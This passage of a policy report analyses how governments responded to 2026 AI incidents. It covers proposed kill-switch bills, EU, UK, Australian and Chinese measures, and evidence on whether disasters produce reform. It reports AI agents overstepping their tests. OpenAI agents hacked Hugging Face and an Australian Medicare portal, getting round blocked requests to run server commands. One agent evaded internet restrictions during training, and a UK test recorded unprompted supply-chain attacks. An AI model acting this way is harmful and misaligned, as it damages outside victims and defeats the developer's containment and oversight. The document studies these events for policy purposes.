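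The new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role (Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*), so its report would be due around the start of February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says it will also examine how companies report AI incidents and how the government could respond better under existing law. That could prove useful, but it is only a study. Clayton has also said that "the risk of not being first is high".

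An official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The investigation could eventually produce binding orders, because the commission enforces consumer protection law. But Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

### No public order against a developer

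There is no evidence that the federal government ordered any developer to do anything because of the attack. The June export order came before the attack. The public learned of that order only when Anthropic announced it, so officials may also have sent OpenAI a private letter, but nothing suggests that they did.

Regulators acted much faster in some earlier cases. About six weeks after Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered reactors to stay shut, and three weeks after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, the TSA had rules for pipeline companies. Both agencies already had authority over the companies they needed to regulate, whereas no American agency licenses AI models. The export power the Commerce Department used in June was poorly suited to the danger in July, because that danger came from agents an American company was running in its own tests.

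Trump claimed in September that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. If he was right, his officials chose not to use it. OpenAI had already paused some of its work, which may have made an order seem unnecessary, and Trump is unlikely to ask for one because he calls the danger a hoax. Most of the first five of the six steps from a warning shot to decisive action occurred after the attack, but the sixth did not.

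### When officials could stop a model

Three of the proposals would let someone outside the company halt a dangerous model, but they differ in who decides and on what grounds. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers the two that are bills. The third, Anthropic's draft, became public on 16 October, when Politico reported that the company had been showing it to members of Congress.

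| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | "Catastrophic harm" |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |

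Accounts of the AI Kill Switch Act differ on when the secretary could act. Stan writes that the secretary could act against a system judged capable of catastrophic harm, while Crowell & Moring write that the power would apply once a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents. Under the second reading, officials could not use the power until such an incident had occurred.

Anthropic's draft avoids that problem because it requires only the risk of a disaster. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft's figures resemble those in California's law on frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that none of the recent incidents caused harm on anything like this scale. Officials would have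 to persuade a judge that such harm was imminent, and they probably could not have done so in July, when the agents had broken into some computer systems but injured nobody. No incident that a developer has disclosed clearly meets the test.

A high threshold for such a strong power is defensible, since officials issued the June order with little justification. Anthropic's draft would prevent a repeat by forbidding any other federal agency or official to suspend a model, a rule in which Anthropic has an obvious interest. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That act explicitly lets officials restrict a model's development and internal use, which matters because the model behind the Hugging Face attack had never been released.

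An emergency threshold cannot do much about warning shots, because a warning shot is by definition smaller than the disaster it warns of. The routine duties in these bills matter more. Under Anthropic's draft, for example, developers would have to report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and let independent evaluators examine their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

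A simpler limitation of the kill switch is that a developer has to know when to use it. OpenAI had a way to turn its agents off in July, but for about a week it did not know that they had attacked anyone. Better monitoring, stricter isolation of tests and a duty to act on early signs would have addressed that failure more directly.

### Data centres, chips and lawsuits

Both binding measures in the sequence deal with other problems. Voters cared most visibly about data centres, the buildings of computers that train and run AI models, which can strain local supplies of power and water. They approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll combined the two, so we can't tell how many of these people were worried about dangerous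 models and how many about their electricity bills.

Congress responded to the electricity bills with a law that Trump signed on 3 December. It requires new data centres to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). It also shortens environmental reviews and limits lawsuits against big construction projects, and the White House expects it to lead to more data centres. So the clearest new federal law on AI since the attack will probably speed up the industry's growth.

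The Commerce Department's November rule is about China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Congress was about to go further in the annual defence bill. By 4 December the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committees had agreed to include three measures, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

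- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the best chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to carry location tracking or a similar safeguard.
- The Match Act would limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Congress had not yet published or passed the final defence bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century. None of the three measures regulates how American companies test or release their models. The push to include them in the bill came largely from a November scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia and a customer that investigators suspected of helping to get restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

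Liability laws would address the cause of the attack more directly, by giving companies a reason to isolate their tests properly. Hawley argued at the hearing on 30 September that AI developers should pay for the harm their products do, as other manufacturers must. He and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have a bill that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies responsible, and Trahan has a similar one in the House. Such laws would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can only pay out what it has. A small break-in, meanwhile, would cost a company of OpenAI's size very little.

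One reading is that the political response does not address the cause of the attack. OpenAI's agents escaped because of how the company trained, isolated and watched them, and neither cheaper household electricity nor a ban on selling chips to China changes those practices. The other reading is that anyone who wants to slow AI down has to start with computing power, because it is the one ingredient of advanced AI that governments can easily see and count. A system for tracking chips could later help governments verify an international agreement. Trump and Johnson also justify their opposition to regulation by the need to stay ahead of China, and a wider American lead would weaken that excuse.

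The second reading makes sense as a long-term strategy, but officials have shown little sign of following it so far. The data-centre law makes building easier, and the chip rules slow only foreign competitors. The best evidence for it is in the election results, where anger about data centres may have helped elect people who will work on model safety. William Lawrence, a new Democratic congressman from Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also wants a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new senator, wants to ban superintelligence and create an independent safety agency.

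### Company pauses and state laws

The companies moved faster than the government, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work within six weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. Reuters reported that by 7 August OpenAI had paused the internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, that did not meet its tightened controls. On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

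The pauses also covered the right activities, testing and training, where the danger had arisen. But each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and OpenAI's repairs failed. On 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got past the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused much of its work on its most capable models and later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These expensive decisions suggest that the company took the problem seriously, but they do not bind its competitors or require OpenAI to act the same way next year.

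Some states had passed laws on frontier models before the attack. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. These laws are the closest thing the United States has to binding rules on model safety, but it isn't clear that they covered the attack. When nobody has been harmed, California requires a report only if a model deceived its developer to escape control in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, and it is debatable whether the Hugging Face agents did that.

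The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator by 39 points in a primary and plans to bring the bill back.

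The FRONTIER Act would originally have barred states for three years from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. A response to the attack could have stopped states from strengthening the only rules that already addressed it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told a panel in Washington in December (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Technology companies argue that 50 sets of rules would be costly, particularly for small firms, and they have a point about conflicting definitions. But Congress has not offered them one national standard instead.

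### Plans for the new Congress

The election of November 2026 may have created an opportunity for reform, whereas an election after the 2008 crisis ended one. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and their leaders promise to make AI a priority when the new Congress meets in January.

They have not agreed on how. Some want a special committee on AI, but several incoming committee chairs oppose the idea because it would take work away from them. Chuck Schumer, who won re-election as the Senate Democrats' leader on 1 December, has not said where he stands. House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members. They want it to investigate AI malfunctions quickly and advise Congress on what to do, a job nobody in Congress had in July.

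Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not accepted the changes, and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Doing so would make the bill stronger but harder to pass. Most bills need 60 Senate votes, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Cruz is a possible ally, since he has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

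Trump can also veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so it would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat voted in favour. Only three House Republicans signed the September letter.

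## Responses to the 2026 incidents outside the United States

OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations besides Hugging Face. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of security incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Other governments therefore had much the same evidence as the US government, and there had also been a breach in Australia.

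### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medicine spending as part of a test tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way to make the server run its commands without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

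Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips |
| 11 September | 84 | Government staff notice the email |
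| 15 September | 88 | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | 97 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |
| 6 October | 109 | OpenAI testifies to a parliamentary inquiry |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 97 days that passed before the public knew, but the government was also slow. Officials rated the breach "low" in impact, and nobody told the AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had. Officials also worried that OpenAI might publish first, and the security chief of the agency that runs Medicare's systems said he would ask the company to disclose nothing without mutual agreement. There are decent reasons to keep a software flaw secret until it is fixed, but the secrecy also gave officials two weeks to prepare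 before the public knew, which they would not get in a focusing event as Birkland defines it.

Albanese set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and supported mandatory reporting of such incidents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). The government was considering a reporting law and examining whether the breach had been illegal. By December it had announced reviews but no binding measure on AI developers, and it expected to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

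A reporting law would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The law would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. Requiring victims to report might have achieved nothing, since Kwon agreed that the Australians might never have found the breach themselves.

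Better monitoring made more difference. By October OpenAI was watching its training runs as they happened, and when an agent hacked a New South Wales government system, the company warned the state within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. No law required this, and it was a big improvement on 83 days. But OpenAI's agents were still breaking into other people's computers three months after the Hugging Face incident.

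### British tests without British powers

On 28 September the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, one of the best government teams for testing frontier models, reported on GPT-6 Astra. It had tested the model before release with OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, as the SolarWinds hack did. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

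These findings are a better warning than most near misses because the institute could repeat the test and count the results. But the institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, delay its release or fix it. It published the findings 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Its access to models depends on the companies' goodwill and now also on the US government's, since the White House asked developers in September to withhold new models from it.

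Britain's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill to do this. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee was concerned with human rights in general, so its bill would cover much more than agents that escape from tests, and would probably take longer to write than a narrower one.

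British emergency planning also has a gap, because the national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it treats AI as something that gradually makes other risks worse, not as a possible emergency in itself. They compare this with pandemic planning. Influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans for it did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. A separate review in 2026 tested all 23 of the government's general response capabilities, which may prove more useful than the list of risks.

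### European enforcement from 2 August

The European Union was in the strongest legal position of any government. Its AI Act has applied duties to developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. On 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can now

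- demand documents and information from a developer
- evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so
- require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with sales of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The timing was a coincidence, because legislators had fixed the date in 2024.

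Later in August the Commission asked developers for information, the mildest of these steps. By early December there was no public sign that it had fined anyone or restricted a model. The Commission may have been cautious, or it may have been following the usual order of an investigation, since officials need evidence first if they want a recall to survive in court.

European reporting rules are also more specific than most. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which requires them to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

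That summer the EU also postponed the Act's new duties for providers of "high-risk" systems, which are those used for purposes such as hiring, lending and policing. An amending law, in force since 27 July, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission, which had proposed the delay in November 2025, argued that the technical standards companies needed were late and that many countries had not yet named the authorities to enforce the rules. It also wanted to reduce costs for business.

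The postponement was proposed eight months before the July attack and covers duties about how people use AI, not how developers contain it, so it was not a retreat in response to the attack. Nor did the attack make legislators reconsider the postponement. The EU's problem was much like the one American regulators faced under Dodd-Frank, in that the law set a deadline but the detailed rules were unfinished.

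### AI in China's emergency plan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the dangers to monitor and prevent, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. China's official planning therefore included AI emergencies well before the 2026 incidents, whereas Britain's risk assessment still does not.

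The plan is less specific than its list suggests. Zhang and colleagues describe non-binding guidelines that a national standards committee issued in September 2025 to fill in the detail. These sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and set out what companies should do before, during and after one. The binding rules, from 2023, require companies to register public-facing generative AI services that could influence opinion and to pass a security assessment first. That assessment is mainly about content, including whether a model upholds "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make developers test for abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping to build a biological weapon, and commit in advance to what they will do if a model has them.

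China's most visible new AI rules of the summer cover services that imitate human companions. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their humanlike custom agents ahead of the rules. The rules took effect on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so they cannot have been a response to it. China is not publicly known to have adopted a binding rule since then on agents that escape their developers.

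### Laws that begin when a model is released

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had never been released, and the Medicare breach also happened during a test. Most existing law on AI models applies when a company offers one to the public.

| Government | Main power over frontier models | Does it reach an unreleased model under test? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No dedicated law | No, though ordinary hacking laws may apply |
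| United Kingdom | No dedicated law; testing by agreement | Only if the developer agrees |
| European Union | Information, evaluation, recall and fines | Debatable |
| China | Assessment before public release | Probably not |

The European entry is debatable because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, while developers of the most capable models are supposed to manage serious risks throughout a model's life. A company already selling one model would struggle to argue that the Commission may not ask how it contains the next one. But a recall would have little effect on a model that nobody outside the company can use.

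Existing authority let the European Commission question developers within weeks, whereas the Act itself had taken more than three years to pass, but it did not bring about binding restraints any sooner. A suitable legal power seems to be neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for decisive action. In June the US Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline within three days under a poorly suited export law, because officials wanted to act. The Commission had a far more suitable law, but the companies it had to consider were American, it could reach most of them only through the European market, and their agents were not known to have seriously hurt any European.

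The case for the European approach is that the Commission can order changes without a new law if its questions reveal poor containment. Australia would have to legislate first.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency line for AI in 2023, at their countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI, in Woodside, California. At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic question and wanted to discuss American export controls. That November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Officials were discussing a channel again by May 2026, two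 months before the Hugging Face attack.

The United States and China held a first formal dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China published nearly the same words a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly on the date of the next exchange ("by November 2026" in the American text, "in November 2026" in the Chinese one).

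It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date for the officials' own dialogue, but neither government is publicly known to have confirmed that it was held.

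The channel could still be valuable. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's power grid during a test, the victim might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the two governments have not published a definition of an incident or said who would answer a call. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents at least set a threshold for notification.

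A government also cannot report what its own companies have not told it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first need to make major developers report serious incidents at home. China already has some reporting rules, while the United States has only state laws.

Even a well-designed hotline fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a dispute over chips could interrupt it. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington announced new chip restrictions, and China threatened to retaliate.

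## Evidence from many disasters, crisis exercises and formal models

Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the September 11 attacks are famous partly because of what governments did afterwards, and accidents that changed nothing are easier to forget. Checking what followed every disaster of a certain kind is therefore more reliable than looking only at famous ones.

### Natural hazards in 85 countries

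*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined whether countries changed policy after floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards. Under a United Nations agreement, governments had graded their own progress on 22 kinds of work to reduce disaster risk, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive). The team compared the change in each country's average grade between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number of hazards that struck the country in the first period, the people killed or affected, and the economic losses. They measured these three against the country's own long-term average, since a flood that would shock one country is routine in another.

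They found no relationship. Of the 85 countries, 63 reported progress, but those that had suffered more than usual generally improved slightly less than the others. This largely held for rich and poor countries, different kinds of hazard, and countries with different starting grades.

The study's weak point is its grades, which governments awarded to themselves and no outsider verified. The scale is also crude, which can hide real effects. Japan's economic losses in the first period, which included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, were more than three times its average, and it overhauled nuclear regulation after Fukushima, yet its grade did not change. Chile's losses were more than five times its average, and its grade rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain in the study.

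So disasters don't usually lead to reform, or at least not to reform that governments report. We can't learn much from the study about the disasters that do. Most floods and storms are also familiar dangers, whereas an AI warning shot would reveal a new one.

### Mass shootings and American gun laws

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, had better data. They collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty American states between 1990 and 2014, along with data on 169 mass shootings that each killed at least four people. They compared changes in law-making in states that had just had a shooting with changes in other states. Because nobody can predict which state will have the next shooting, the shooting probably caused the difference.

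A mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills the following year in the state where it happened, or about 2.4 extra bills. Mass shootings caused only 0.13% of gun deaths, but one study estimated, very roughly, that each death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun murders. The legislature's response then depended on which party controlled it.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
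|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | up 48% | up 11%, not statistically significant |
| Gun laws passed | up 32% | up 7%, not statistically significant |
| Laws that loosen gun control | up 115% | no significant change |
| Laws that tighten gun control | no significant change | no significant change |

Republican legislators, who mostly believe that armed citizens deter killers, used the attention to pass laws they already favoured. After shootings that killed ten or more people, however, both Republican and Democratic legislatures passed more laws tightening gun control. That result comes from only 11 cases, but a later one fits it. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a gun to 21 and let courts take guns from dangerous people. It also let some school staff carry guns, and extended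 this to classroom teachers a year later.

The study compares states, so it misses any nationwide response. Two people judged from summaries whether each law tightened or loosened gun control. They agreed only about half the time, so the results on direction use just 37% of the laws. The balance between supporters and opponents of gun control can also change. Poliquin later told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun-control advocates to be better prepared with specific policies than their predecessors.

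For AI, the finding about party control matters more than the size of the effect. An incident may reliably lead to bills, as the Hugging Face attack did, but the people in office decide which bills become law, and in December 2026 they passed a bill that makes data centres easier to build.

### Relief or prevention

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often responded by trying to widen or contain the issue. This is better evidence that a warning shot would change debate than that it would produce a law, because an issue can dominate debate for years without leading to one.

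The debate after a disaster may also focus on relief instead of prevention. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on Birkland's work compare what witnesses told Congress about earthquakes and hurricanes. Witnesses in both fields talked mainly about relief when a hearing concerned a specific disaster. In other hearings, hurricane witnesses still talked about relief, but earthquake witnesses discussed the national programme for reducing earthquake damage. Earthquakes had an organised group of engineers and scientists who argued for prevention in quiet years, while hurricanes largely lacked one. AI already has such a group, and this evidence suggests that it may do some of its most useful work between incidents.

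Focusing events can still break a deadlock. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the Alaskan coast, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, according to the publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster*. A 1990 law then made oil companies pay more for their spills and required tankers to have double hulls, phased in over 25 years. The public could see the harm and knew who had caused it, and legislators had already been arguing over oil-spill bills for more than a decade.

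### Public opinion after AI incidents

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the crash undid most of a recent decline in public fear of self-driving cars. In surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, the share of American drivers who would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car fell from 78% at the start of 2017 to 63% late that year. It rose to 73% in April 2018 and was still 71% early the next year. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. Congress was considering a bill on self-driving cars at the time but never passed it.

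People can also become more worried without an accident. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, to 52% the following August. It was still 50% in 2025. Other things happened between the first two surveys, including public warnings from well-known AI researchers, so we can't attribute the rise to ChatGPT alone.

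Experiments can separate causes better. In 13 experiments published in 2023, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung told about 3,700 participants about a mistake in a public service, such as a wrong decision on benefits, and varied whether an AI or a human official had made it. People who read about the AI's mistake were more likely to expect other AI systems to make it too. A warning shot depends on people generalising in this way. But expecting a second benefits system to fail is a much smaller step than expecting a catastrophe, and the sceptics in Philip Tetlock's study hardly changed their minds even when they imagined 100,000 deaths.

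An incident may not raise support for regulation much, because support is already high. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. An incident could change how much voters care about the issue compared with prices or immigration, but a question about support does not measure that.

### Officials in simulated crises

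Researchers have also put officials and experts through imaginary AI crises. The largest series comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Players act as the president's senior national security team and recommend a response to a sudden crisis (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). A session lasts about two hours. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 sessions on nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session.

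Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that, after four sessions, players most wanted a way to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, infrastructure that could withstand an attack, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. A government cannot produce any of these during an emergency.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions of an exercise in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic. The 119 participants included senior officials. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report (2026), players consistently preferred to build up defences, such as vaccines and early detection, and the exercises suggested that containing the AI capability was probably infeasible. If real officials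 reacted the same way, even an AI-assisted pandemic might lead to more spending on medicine and few new limits on AI developers.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France to play cabinet members in a crisis exercise (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with an AI model that the players' own government had backed. This is awkward for a regulator, because restraining the model means admitting that the government supported a dangerous product.

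Some exercises leave players unsure what is happening. *Responding to the Unknown* describes one in which the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gave players ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then added signs of foreign interference. A team that blames a foreign government will probably respond very differently from one that blames the software.

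Players in crisis exercises can also make things worse. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes 12 former officials, academics and researchers playing Intelligence Rising, a game about AI and world politics, in Paris. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told them this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

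Crisis exercises have a decent record of finding weaknesses, but finding them does not ensure that governments fix them. In 2016 a British exercise called Cygnus showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. In 2019 the US health department simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China, and participants were confused about which agency was in charge and ran short of protective equipment. Both problems returned during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020.

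Exercises are a less reliable guide to what leaders will choose. Reid Pauly examined 26 American war games from the Cold War in which players could use nuclear weapons. He found that the players were very reluctant to do so, as real leaders have been. But AI exercises leave out much of what shapes a real decision. Players don't risk losing an election, a donor or market share, and most have agreed to spend an afternoon taking AI risk seriously. Two months after RAND published the virus exercise, the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline within hours of a letter. The two situations differ, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers much more easily than anyone can contain an ability that has already spread. Even so, few people would have predicted the order from the exercise.

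### Plans a government could make beforehand

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) ask how the US government would detect and handle three emergencies: an AI that escapes human control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign state, and a public model that helps someone make a biological weapon. They recommend a dedicated emergency unit, written plans with agreed triggers, regular drills, and a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency. They also want the government to regularly interview employees at AI companies and to station inspectors there, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants.

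The inspectors and interviews look the most valuable after the events of 2026. In the team's story about an escaping AI, some employees are frightened by what they see but don't know whom to tell. OpenAI had warning signs for weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and an inspector might have taken those signs more seriously. But inspectors can grow complacent, as the NRC's did.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes defining incidents in advance. Before releasing a model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not, for example, make serious cyberattacks much easier. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if nobody got hurt. The developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it, and the responsible agency could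 then order every relevant developer to fix the weakness, including those that had no incident.

This partly answers Gwern Branwen's complaint that people never agree on what counts as a warning, because the developer says beforehand what would prove it wrong. But the rules apply only once a model is released to the public, so they would not have covered the Hugging Face attack unless the government had extended them to internal use. The proposal says this is possible in principle.

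Mengesha and colleagues tested which government capabilities would be useful under different strategies. Mobilising government agencies and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy, so a government could start on both before it decides which danger is most likely. When the team counted only measures that would stop a crisis outright, containing a model already in use ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios. Mobilising agencies qualified in only 4%.

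They also warn that planners can pick a biased set of scenarios. The United States once drew up a list of essential emergency capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. A government that planned for AI emergencies just after the Hugging Face attack might likewise prepare almost entirely for escaped hacking agents.

### Why a worse disaster might not slow a race

The evidence so far is about how governments treat dangers within their borders. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan models two rivals, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all the mental work humans can. He concludes that a warning shot by itself would not slow them down.

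Each rival can deploy first or let the other do so. Write V for the value of a safe AGI, p for the chance that it is safe, D for what a disaster would cost each side, and I for the cost of deploying. S is the share of the benefits that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are:

- Deploying first: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Coming second: SpV − (1 − p)D

The disaster term, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines because a disaster hurts both sides equally no matter who caused it. It therefore cancels out when a rival compares the two options, leaving the advantage of going first, (1 − 2S)pV − I, which doesn't depend on D.

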